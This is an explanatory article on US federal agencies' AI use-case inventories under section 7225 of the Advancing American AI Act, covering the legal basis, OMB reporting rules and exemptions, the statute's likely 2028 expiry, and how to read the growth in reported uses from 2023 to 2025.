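# Federal AI use-case inventories under section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act

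## The legal duty to keep and publish an inventory

An AI use-case inventory is a US federal agency's list of the ways it uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. Nearly every civilian agency has to keep one, from cabinet departments to small commissions, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, issues reporting instructions each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines an AI use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Each agency posts its inventory on its website, and OMB merges them into a government-wide consolidated inventory. The 2025 consolidated inventory held 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according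 to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

The duty rests on a statute, an executive order and an OMB memorandum, which differ mostly in who can change or revoke them. A statute binds the executive branch until Congress changes it or it expires. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and any later president can revoke it. An OMB memorandum tells agencies how to carry out a statute or an order, and OMB can replace it at any time, as long as the new version still complies with the law above it.

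### The text of section 7225

The duty comes from section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense authorization law and which took effect on 23 December 2022. The section has four short subsections, and its official text appears as a note in Title 40 of the U.S. Code (*Public Buildings, Property, and Works*).

Subsection (a) imposes the duty indirectly. It orders the Director of OMB to consult the councils where agencies' technology and data chiefs meet, and then to "require the head of each agency" to keep an inventory. An agency therefore has to read OMB's instructions to learn what it must do, and OMB has a great deal of freedom in writing them.

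The agency head must "prepare and maintain" an inventory that includes "current and planned uses", so a tool still in development or procurement belongs on the list. The agency must also share the inventory with other agencies and make it available to the public. Congress required both only "to the extent practicable", and made both subject to laws and policies that protect privacy, sensitive law enforcement and national security information. It attached no such qualifier to the duty to keep the inventory. Read literally, the Act requires an agency to keep a complete list but allows it to share only part of it, which is why OMB sees some use cases that are withheld from the public. The Act does not define "practicable", and it leaves the manner of publication to the Director.

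Under subsection (b), the Director "is encouraged" to find a host for an online public directory, which would serve the public and companies that want to sell to the government, and would help agencies find use cases they have in common. OMB publishes such a file, but the section does not require it to. Subsection (c) lets the interagency councils coordinate the sharing of inventories. Subsection (d) exempts the Department of Defense, and section 7228 exempts the intelligence community.

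Section 7225 uses the word "continuously" rather than "annual". Taken at face value, this is stricter, since it implies a list that is always up to date. The yearly schedule comes from the executive order and from OMB. The section does not list questions for agencies to answer or define "use case". It also has no risk categories, so it treats a meeting scheduler the same as a system for detecting benefit fraud. OMB added risk categories later, in memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21. The section sets no penalty and, unlike the sections on either side of it, does not require anyone to brief Congress.

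The Small Business Administration (SBA) is one example of what happens to an agency that falls behind. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline and more than three years after the Act. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, criticized the SBA for following the reporting requirements inconsistently. Later that month the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would make the SBA report to Congress on its AI use every year. In September the agency's inspector general found that the new inventory omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, and recommended a process for collecting every use case and updating the list at least once a year. The SBA agreed. This pressure from auditors and Congress took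 years to arrive, and none of it came from section 7225 itself.

### How the duty survived a change of president

The inventories predate the Act. President Trump created them in section 5 of *Executive Order 13960*, signed on 3 December 2020. The order gave the Chief Information Officers Council 60 days to publish the criteria and format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare an inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive" use cases, and had to do so again every year. After completing its inventory, an agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies and 120 days to publish it. Under that timetable, the first public lists were due by late November 2021, but agencies didn't begin publishing until June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

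When Congress put the duty into statute six months later, it copied the order's language on sharing and publication almost word for word. Under section 5(c) of the order, agencies must also use the inventory to check their existing AI against the order's principles, which include accuracy, security and regular monitoring, and then draw up plans to fix or retire whatever falls short. Section 7225 has no equivalent requirement, so an agency keeping an inventory only under the statute must disclose its AI uses but need not act on what it finds.

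President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 moved the work to OMB. Section 10.1(e) directed OMB's Director to issue inventory instructions every year under section 7225 and to update or replace the guidance that came from the 2020 order (Federal Register, 2023). The 2024 round followed from this directive, and the Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* lists the round's legal bases as the 2020 order, the Act and OMB memorandum M-24-10.

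On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Executive Order 14110 along with many other Biden orders. Agencies still had to keep inventories because Executive Order 14110 had replaced the guidance under Executive Order 13960 but left that order in force, and because no president can rescind a statute. In memorandum M-25-21, issued that April, OMB told agencies to keep "updating their annual AI use case inventory". The 2025 instructions cite the Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21.

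OMB's GitHub page for its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* describes the file as "consistent with" section 5 of the order but "pursuant to" the Act and the memorandum. Lawyers generally reserve "pursuant to" for the authority that compels an action, so OMB may rank the Act and the memorandum above the order as sources of the duty. Two phrases are weak evidence, though the council's page for 2024 makes the same distinction.

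On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the most recent order to affect the inventories, which changed what agencies call them. Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The Commerce Department's inventory page is now titled *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* and restates the same duty under the new name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the statutory one. Even a new definition might not apply to the inventories automatically. Stanciuc traces the order's definition to 15 U.S.C. 9401, whereas section 7225 uses the definition in the defense authorization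 law for fiscal 2019, which Congress would also have to change.

### Which agencies the order and the Act cover

The Act covers more agencies than the order. Both start from the definition of "agency" in 44 U.S.C. 3502(1), which includes the executive departments, government corporations, other establishments in the executive branch and the independent regulatory agencies. But the order, unlike the Act, excludes the independent regulatory agencies in paragraph (5) of the same section, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president.

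For these regulators, the statute created a new duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was among the first handful of agencies to post a 2025 inventory, as FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted.

### One reporting cycle

OMB circulated instructions for the 2025 inventories within the government on 27 June 2025. Earlier administrations had posted their instructions online, but OMB did not publish these. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* made the details public. Agencies had until 4 November to submit their inventories to OMB and until 2 December to post them.

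The federal government then shut down for lack of funding and was still shut down on 4 November, when inventories were due to be submitted. In a December podcast interview reported by FedScoop, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said that the administration was allowing for the lost days and the coming holidays, and that there would be no "major delay". The revised instructions moved submission to 22 December 2025 and posting to 28 January 2026, about seven and eight weeks later than first planned. They still called for agencies to update their inventories "after December 2, 2025" to reflect new safeguards for riskier uses. That date looks like a leftover from the first timetable, since agencies no longer had to publish until late January.

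Agencies submit their inventories through an OMB web form. Each agency certifies which of 20 common uses of commercial AI it has, such as drafting documents or sorting email, and files a separate entry for each of its other use cases. OMB works with the agency to review the entries against the required data fields. The agency then removes whatever the law protects from disclosure and posts the rest as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open, at a web address ending in "/ai". An agency that uses no AI must email OMB and post a notice saying so at the same address. Every covered agency should therefore have a list or a notice there, so outsiders can easily make a first check on compliance.

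As its last step, OMB compiles the agencies' public lists into a consolidated inventory, which therefore omits withheld use cases, and publishes it on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The completed 2025 file came out in April 2026, about ten months after the first instructions. OMB encourages agencies to update their own pages between rounds. If an agency does not, a project it starts just after the deadline can stay out of public view for most of a year, which is hard to reconcile with the word "continuously" in the Act.

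It is unclear whether instructions exist for the 2026 cycle. None appear to have become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because OMB kept the previous year's instructions internal and a reporter had to obtain them. Without public instructions, the public has no deadline to hold agencies to.

### When the statutory duty ends

Section 7225 implies an end date of 21 February 2028. Congress told the Director to impose the requirement no later than 60 days after enactment, "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The Act became law on 23 December 2022, so the 60 days ended on 21 February 2023, and the five years are counted from that date.

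The better reading seems to be that the duty ends in February 2028, though there is a case for 23 December 2027. "Not later than" sets only the latest possible start, and agencies were already keeping inventories under the 2020 order when the Act passed, so the five-year period arguably began at enactment. Two neighboring provisions, sections 7224(d) and 7226, do lapse on 23 December 2027. But both say "5 years after the date of enactment of this Act", and Congress used different words for the inventories. Courts tend to treat such a difference within one statute as deliberate, which supports the later date.

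The two-month gap between the possible expiry dates matters mainly because it falls in the middle of a reporting cycle. If the 2027 round follows the revised 2025 calendar, agencies would submit their inventories on 22 December 2027, one day before the earlier expiry date, and publish them on 28 January 2028, five weeks after it. An agency that preferred not to publish could argue that its duty to do so had expired. OMB could avoid the problem by returning to the original autumn timetable, which would put both deadlines before either expiry date.

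No extension seems to have become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI statute as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not concern inventories. The closest pending bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, which Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced on 27 April and the House referred to seven committees. Its section 312 would create a council of agencies' chief AI officers to oversee compliance with "existing requirements" to inventory and publish use cases. The sponsors took the duty as given in that section, which does not extend it. The bill will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The House committee's bill on the SBA would require yearly reports from only one agency.

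The previous Congress came closer to permanent rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024*, H.R. 7532, would have added requirements for governing federal AI to title 44, alongside the permanent law on government information. It left committee on 18 December 2024. The U.S. Senate (2024) had its own bill on federal AI use, the PREPARED for AI Act by Gary Peters and Thom Tillis, which had left committee two days earlier. A substitute text for that bill in the U.S. Senate committee excluded the independent regulators from its definition of "agency", as the 2020 order does. Both bills lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

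If section 7225 expires and is not replaced, Executive Order 13960, which has no end date, will still require annual inventories. But the order is a weaker legal basis. It covers only non-classified and non-sensitive uses, and independent regulators would have no express duty to keep an inventory. Under section 10(c) of the order, members of the public have no right to enforce it in court, and a president could revoke it quickly.

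One other statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, would outlast section 7225. It requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years for ten years, so that duty continues into the 2030s. After OMB issues each version, every agency must post either a plan for following the memorandum or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to. The Act does not require an inventory, so an agency could comply by publishing a plan for governing its AI without listing what it uses the AI for.

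## What agencies must list and what they may leave out

The Act defines AI, and OMB's instructions set nearly all the other rules for what an inventory contains, including most of the grounds for leaving a use out.

### What counts as AI

The Act borrows its definition from section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) reproduces all five parts, which cover:

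- systems that handle varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data and improve with experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- sets of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
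- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

A system that fits any one of the five is AI. This wording could cover expert systems, in which programmers write every rule by hand, but OMB narrows it. Memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes) and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count as AI, and human oversight doesn't affect whether it counts. A small statistical model that predicts late payments is therefore AI, even though a huge program that does the same job using only human-written rules is not. OMB gave agencies the same interpretation in 2024.

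### Why one product can yield many entries

OMB defines a use case by the "specific scenario" in which an agency uses AI, so the inventory counts uses rather than products, models or contracts. One product can therefore appear in many entries. Government Executive (2026) found 102 entries in the 2025 inventory that ran on some version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Agencies also divide the same kind of use differently. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) linked entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* and found two Justice Department entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and one from the US National Central Bureau. The Department of Veterans Affairs made separate entries for two groups of scanners with the same reported output. The 2025 instructions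 let an agency report a use once for all its offices if it is one of 20 common commercial tasks. They have no rule for splitting or merging other uses, so an agency with one such tool in five bureaus could reasonably file one entry or five.

Each entry in the 2025 inventories has one of four stages. A pre-deployment use is in development or acquisition, and a pilot is in a limited test. A deployed use is one that the agency has authorized or is using in its work. A retired use appeared in the previous year's inventory but has since stopped, and the agency must report it as retired once before dropping it. In 2024, agencies had to keep retired uses listed and mark them as no longer in use.

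The 2024 instructions also applied from an earlier point, counting a use as planned once an agency had committed money or staff to it or approved a formal plan. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first of the five stages in the 2024 instructions, "initiated", required only a documented purpose and high-level requirements. The 2025 wording does not clearly cover a project that an agency has funded but not begun to build or buy. The Act's reference to "planned uses" suggests that such a project belongs on the list, as does OMB's instruction in both years to "err on the side of inclusion" in doubtful cases. Agencies must also list AI embedded in other software and AI that a contractor built or bought for them.

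### The questionnaire

Das and colleagues counted 10 fields in the 2023 public file, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Only eight subjects appear in all three files. The table shows some of the main changes.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and outputs | One summary | Purpose and benefits together; outputs | Problem, benefits and outputs separately |
| AI technique | Free text | No question | Choice from a fixed list |
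| Supplier | No question | Contract number | Vendor name |
| Data behind the model | No question | Agency-owned data | Any data |
| Access to computing and developer tools | No question | Several questions | No question |
| Common commercial AI | No question | A question in each entry | A separate agency-wide file |

Some information became more complete even as the number of questions fell. The share of entries that named a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025, once agencies could pick from a list. But answers such as "classical machine learning" are vaguer than those from 2023, when some agencies named regressions and convolutional neural networks.

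In 2025, OMB also dropped a more useful question, which had asked whether documentation such as performance metrics and intended use was available for review within the agency. In 2024, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation and 16.3% reported none, according to Das and colleagues. Without the question, readers can't tell from the 2025 inventory whether agencies have improved.

The fields an agency must complete for an entry depend on the use case's stage and level of risk, and no entry requires every field. Entries for deployed high-impact uses include nine further questions about safeguards.

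### Defense, intelligence and national security systems

Section 7225(d) exempts the whole Department of Defense from the inventory requirement, so its AI can be left off the public list regardless of what the AI does or how harmless disclosure would be. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it could compare inventories at only 11 because Defense did not have to report one.

The Act itself excludes intelligence agencies, as do the 2020 order and OMB. Section 7228, printed under the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, provides that nothing in the Act applies to "any element of the intelligence community", as the National Security Act of 1947 defines it. OMB cites this section and section 7225(d) in M-25-21 when it exempts the same bodies from listing use cases in their AI strategies. Several civilian departments contain an intelligence office. Because the exemption applies to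 an "element", it covers only that office, and the rest of the department is still subject to the inventory requirement.

Both years' instructions exclude AI that is a component of a national security system, which is a government information system used for intelligence, military or related purposes, as defined in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). M-25-21 does not cover such AI either. Section 7225 has no such exclusion and allows national security to limit only sharing and publication. For a civilian department outside the intelligence community, the exclusion therefore rests on executive policy, and OMB could narrow it without new legislation. An agency that runs the same model on an ordinary office network must list that use, because the exclusion depends on the system the model is part of.

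These boundaries barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the Defense Department's reporting did. In 2024, OMB told the department to collect information on its use cases internally and to report "aggregate metrics" to OMB and the public every year, as required by section 3(a)(v) of memorandum M-24-10. The instructions did not specify the metrics and only referred agencies to an online form.

M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, has no equivalent. A note in its table of deadlines exempts the department from inventorying "individual use cases", and neither the memorandum nor OMB's 2025 instructions call for totals instead. The department must still report waivers, which are written decisions by an agency's chief AI officer to set aside one or more of the minimum risk management practices for a particular high-impact use. Under the 2025 instructions, the department must tell OMB within 30 days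 of granting or revoking a waiver, and it had to publish summaries of its active waivers by 3 April 2026.

### Research

OMB also created the research exemption, which is not in the Act. In 2024 it covered research and development as OMB broadly defines it for budgeting, which includes devising new applications of existing knowledge. Agencies still had to list any research use that controlled or significantly influenced a decision about individuals, or that had an approved agreement to move it into operations. Officials at the Energy Department and NASA told GAO that this clarified definition had lowered their totals.

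In its 2025 instructions, OMB kept both exceptions but narrowed the exemption to AI used for "basic research or applied research". M-25-21 defines basic research as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge without a specific application in mind, and applied research as original investigation into how to meet a specific practical aim. OMB also added a third exception, for research whose purpose is "to develop particular AI applications for agency use".

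This third exception probably matters most because it applies much earlier in a project. An astronomer who uses a model to sort telescope images is still exempt. But a laboratory that sets out to build a fraud detector for its own department must list the project from the start, whereas in 2024 it could have waited for an approved transfer.

### Withheld use cases

When an agency withholds a use case from the public list, it still reports it to OMB. The legal basis for withholding is section 7225(a)(3) of the Act, which limits publication. OMB's instructions allow an agency to remove a use case if sharing it would conflict with applicable law and government-wide policy, and cite the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. 552) as an example. Those exemptions cover classified records, trade secrets and some law enforcement files, among other things.

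If only some details of an entry qualify for protection, the agency must publish the rest. The Department of Labor, for example, withheld particular fields in some of its 2025 entries.

OMB also says that agencies may not withhold a use case solely because it "is not public-facing". They may not withhold one to hide waste, lawbreaking or their own mistakes, or to "prevent embarrassment to an organization or agency". The 2024 instructions had the same list.

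In 2024, agencies had to justify each withheld use, under the question "If yes, why?" on OMB's form, and publish aggregate metrics on these uses. The 2025 instructions contain neither requirement, and the only question on the form is whether to withhold the use. Waivers are again the exception. An agency must publish how many of its withheld uses have one, and how many safeguards it has waived for each. Otherwise, the public file contains no sign of a use that an agency removes in full. Agencies still may not withhold a use on the forbidden grounds, but outsiders are unlikely to notice if they do.

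### Common commercial AI

In 2025, agencies could report 20 common commercial tasks collectively, including scheduling meetings, transcribing calls, summarizing long reports, writing code, managing cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by face. For each task, the agency answers yes or no, names the product and estimates the number of licenses or users.

An entry can contain very little detail. In OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission said it uses AI to edit images and other public affairs material, named "Microsoft 365 apps" and reported 1–100 users. For some agencies, a table of such answers is the entire inventory. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the US International Trade Commission found no covered use beyond its commercial products, which include Copilot for drafting documents and sorting email.

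In 2024, agencies answered the equivalent question within each entry by indicating whether the use was one of 19 listed commercial tasks. Das and colleagues found that the share of agencies reporting each task rose for all 14 tasks that appeared in both years, including from 39.0% to 86.7% for summarizing long reports. They attribute some of the rise to growing adoption and some to the new format, since answering yes once for a whole agency is easier than filing an entry for each use.

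OMB explains in the instructions that, because AI is now so common in office software, it is "impracticable to require individualized reporting" of every instance. It adds that agencies' "statutory obligations" prevent them from leaving these uses out entirely.

The Act's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation, and both examples are on OMB's list of 20 tasks. OMB still seems right on its second point, that the exclusion does not apply, because the inventory duty refers to "use cases" and not to "systems". OMB's first point has a weakness, since the Act's "practicable" qualifier does not apply to the duty to keep a list. The best defense of the shortcut is probably that Congress left "use case" undefined, which gives OMB room to treat a common task across a whole agency as one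 use case.

Das and colleagues object that the change left the most widespread federal AI "without a use-level account". In the 2025 commercial file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about what data went into it or who checked its output. The objection is serious because a task's name reveals little about the stakes. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" could describe a press digest or a disability claimant's medical history.

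As a safeguard, OMB requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually, even if it runs on an ordinary office product. This works only if the agency knows how its staff use the product and classifies those uses correctly. Still, separate entries for every office that drafts memos with Copilot would make the unusual uses hard to find among thousands of near-identical rows. A short description of the most sensitive use under each task would have addressed much of the objection with little extra work.

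### Four cases

Suppose the Army uses a model to predict which spare parts its bases will need. The Army belongs to the Department of Defense, so section 7225(d) exempts the model, even if it runs on an ordinary business system. A civilian agency with the same model would have to list it. The department should have counted the model in its aggregate metrics in 2024, but the 2025 instructions do not call for this.

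Section 7228 exempts an intelligence unit inside a civilian department, such as the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, if the unit is legally an element of the intelligence community. Any other unit with "intelligence" in its name must report its AI to OMB unless the AI is part of a national security system, and it can keep an entry off the public list only if the law protects the information.

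A ready-made chatbot that drafts memos falls under one of the 20 common tasks, so it does not need a separate entry. Instead, the agency answers yes for that task, names the product and estimates the number of users. If the agency built the chatbot itself, it probably needs its own entry, since OMB justifies the shortcut only for off-the-shelf products. A chatbot also needs its own entry if its drafts become a principal basis for decisions such as those about people's benefits, because that use is high-impact.

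Under both the 2024 and 2025 instructions, an agency must list a research model that has an approved agreement for transfer into operations, unless a defense, intelligence or national security exclusion applies. In 2024, that approval often ended the model's exemption. Under the 2025 rule, an agency that had always meant to build a tool for its own use should have listed the model earlier, so approval matters mainly for projects that began as general science and turned out to be useful.

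## What the totals from 2023 to 2025 measure

OMB's consolidated inventory held 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to Das and colleagues, who worked from OMB's files. This fivefold increase is not a reliable measure of growth in federal AI use, because OMB twice changed what agencies had to report during that period and well under half of the 2025 entries describe AI that an agency has deployed.

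### What the 2025 file contains

Five agencies filed just over half of the 2025 entries. The table compares their 2025 counts, as GovExec reported them, with the 2024 counts in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

| Agency | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | +65% |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | +2,261% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | +60% |
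| Energy | 79 | 340 | +330% |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | +31% |
| All other agencies | 1,296 | 1,718 | +33% |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | +69% |

In 2024 NASA reported the same number of uses as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Homeland Security and the Interior Department were in the top five that year, but NASA and Energy have since replaced them.

More than half of the 2025 uses were still in development or testing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB's data file, counts 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. These total 3,273, leaving 338 entries without a stage. Two other analyses of OMB's data fit these counts. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put retired uses at roughly 9% of the total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)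 put pilots and pre-deployment uses at nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,818 deployed and piloted uses, which equals AI Analytics' 1,480 plus the 338 entries without a stage. The higher figure probably comes from subtracting the pre-deployment and retired entries from the total and assuming that the rest were in use. Depending on what those 338 entries are, between 29% and 38% of the file describes deployed AI. GovExec called the health department's 447 entries "active", but that number includes entries at every stage.

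Science was the largest topic in 2025, with 758 entries, ahead of administration (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285) and health (272). It came first partly because NASA's list grew so much and partly because OMB redrew the categories. In 2024 a single category, "mission-enabling," covered administration, technology, procurement, finance and cybersecurity. Martorana (2025), then federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that this category included about 46% of the uses first published that year. The four matching topics for 2025 total 961 entries, so internal support work still had more entries than science. All of these counts are somewhat low because agencies left the topic blank for many uses.

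The topics of an agency's entries mostly follow its mission. Brookings found that law enforcement accounted for 54% of the Justice Department's entries and 36% of Homeland Security's, and health and medical services for 45% of those from Veterans Affairs. At the Social Security Administration, 17 of 33 entries supported benefits and other public services.

### Why reports of the rise differ

GovExec and Global Government Forum reported that the inventory grew by 105% in 2025. FedScoop reported growth of nearly 70%, and Brookings reported 69%. All four used the same 2025 total but compared it with different versions of the 2024 file.

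OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after agencies' submissions were due. FedScoop later noted that several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added the Departments of Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66) and Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Those 376 entries account for the whole increase to 2,133. The 105% growth figure starts from 1,757, so it counts the Justice Department's year-old list as new in 2025. The 69% figure is better because it starts from 2,133.

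The same confusion affects the 2024 figures. When the first 2024 file came out, FedScoop reported that the total had more than doubled from 710. With the late agencies included, it had tripled. Martorana wrote that agencies had more than doubled "their AI use", although the file could show only that they had reported more use.

Counts of participating agencies also differ, probably because some include agencies that filed only OMB's separate form for common commercial products, as the US International Trade Commission did. AI Analytics and Brookings give 41 agencies for 2025, the number with individual entries, while GovExec and Global Government Forum give 56. Das and colleagues found 45 agencies in the commercial file. If the 56 are all the agencies that appear in either file, 30 filed both individual entries and the commercial form, 11 filed only individual entries and 15 filed only the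 commercial form.

The 2024 file also covered 41 agencies, but not the same ones. Nine agencies reported individual uses for the first time in 2025, according to Brookings, so at least nine from the 2024 file must have dropped out. Some of the agencies that dropped out may just have moved a few office chatbots to the new form.

### How much of the rise is new use

Agencies added 1,478 entries in 2025, 407 of them from NASA. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency's increase came from changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 list, after which NASA included research and development uses it had not reported before. She said there was no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use behind the increase. Excluding NASA, the government's total rose about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186.

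The Energy Department may be a similar case. Its total has changed with the research rules before. It rose in 2023, when the department cited a clarification of what counted as research, and fell in 2024, when OMB clarified the definition again. If its 261 additional entries in 2025 have the same cause, it makes sense to leave out both agencies, which reduces the rise to 40%.

The separate form for commercial AI, by contrast, makes the increase look smaller, because the 3,611 entries leave out some routine office uses that the 2,133 include. It is unclear how many. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that better reporting and new uses probably both contributed to the rise, as did NASA.

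A more direct test would be to follow each use from year to year. This is difficult because the 2024 file had no identifier column and 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. Das and colleagues instead linked entries by title, description and bureau, and checked the most likely of the uncertain pairs by hand. They matched 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025. That leaves 2,279 entries in 2025 with no known predecessor, which is a rough upper limit on new uses because agencies had renamed, split or merged some of the old ones. Another 801 entries from 2024 have no known successor, even though OMB told agencies to list a retired use once more before dropping it.

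The totals can fall while use grows. For fiscal 2022, GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, with NASA and the Commerce Department reporting the most. OMB's file for 2023 listed 710, from 21 agencies. Agencies are very unlikely to have abandoned two-fifths of their AI uses between the two counts.

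More likely, the two counts covered different things. The inventories that GAO examined were supposed to mark whether each use was releasable, so GAO's count may include uses that were left out of the public file. Some agencies had also listed projects at stages such as "exploratory", and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. NASA had one of the highest counts in 2022, then listed 18 entries in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which is hard to explain except by changes in what it reported.

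Counting only AI in operation avoids part of this problem, because much of the disputed research has never reached that stage. GAO found about 200 uses in operation in fiscal 2022, and the 2025 file lists at least 1,040. This fivefold increase is approximate, because more agencies reported in 2025 and the definitions of the stages had changed, but it is better evidence of growth than the overall totals.

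The increase in generative AI uses is another sign that some of the growth is real. In GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the total number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, which accounts for nearly half of that increase. GAO identified them by searching the entries and asking the agencies to correct the results, which all but Veterans Affairs did in time. Generative AI tools became widely available only in late 2022, so few of these uses can be old systems that agencies had forgotten to report. However, more than half of the 282 were in the first two stages of development, so much of this growth consisted of plans.

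### What the audits found

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public sources in October and November 2022 for the inventories of up to 220 federal agencies. Nearly half of the agencies had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. This was just before the Act passed, when only the 2020 order applied.

Some of the missing inventories may reflect confusion over who had to comply. The order did not name the agencies it covered, and an outsider could not tell whether an agency without an inventory used no AI or had ignored the order. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that the government state which agencies must report and how to interpret a missing inventory. OMB later required agencies without AI to post a notice, which addresses the second point if agencies follow the rule.

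For its 2023 review, GAO examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies, three of which reported no AI. Of the other 20 agencies, five gave complete information for every use, while 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, such as entries with no stage of development. GAO recommended that each of the 15 fill in the required information and correct its data to match the instructions.

GAO's website marks four of the review's 35 recommendations as carried out, and none of them is among those 15. Two concerned an inventory of job rotation programs at the Office of Personnel Management, and one concerned a review of the Transportation Department's legal authority over AI. The fourth was for a public roadmap of OMB's AI policy. GAO considered that recommendation fulfilled by Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded.

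Most of these status notes date from 2024. In its 2025 report, GAO confirmed that nine of the 15 inventory recommendations remained open that July, but it did not cover the other six agencies. An agency can make some progress while its recommendation remains open. Homeland Security, for instance, sent GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but did not provide a copy. GAO again found duplicate entries and empty fields in the 2023 and 2024 data but judged the data reliable enough for a general overview.

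### Better lists that still undercount

There is good evidence that the inventories have improved. Brookings counted 21 participating agencies in 2023 and 41 in 2025. The number of large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) stayed at 13, while midsize agencies rose from eight to 17 and small ones (under 1,000) from none to 11. Das and colleagues found that agencies also left fewer required answers blank as the inventory grew.

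The Justice Department's lists have improved a great deal. Its 2022 disclosures filled one page and named a single FBI use, a system for analyzing crime tips, according to *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation from NAIAC, the committee that advises the president on AI. The department's *AI Inventory* reports 241 entries in 2024, a 1,507% increase that implies only 15 the year before. All 42 of the department's components answered the request for data.

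The improvement is uneven, though. Das and colleagues examined four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those given in 2024 but missing in 2025. Large agencies filed 76% of all entries in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. They averaged 211 entries each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. Brookings suggests that small agencies may lack the staff and money to experiment with AI. Differences in mission also matter, and some of the shift toward large agencies probably comes from NASA's new way of reporting.

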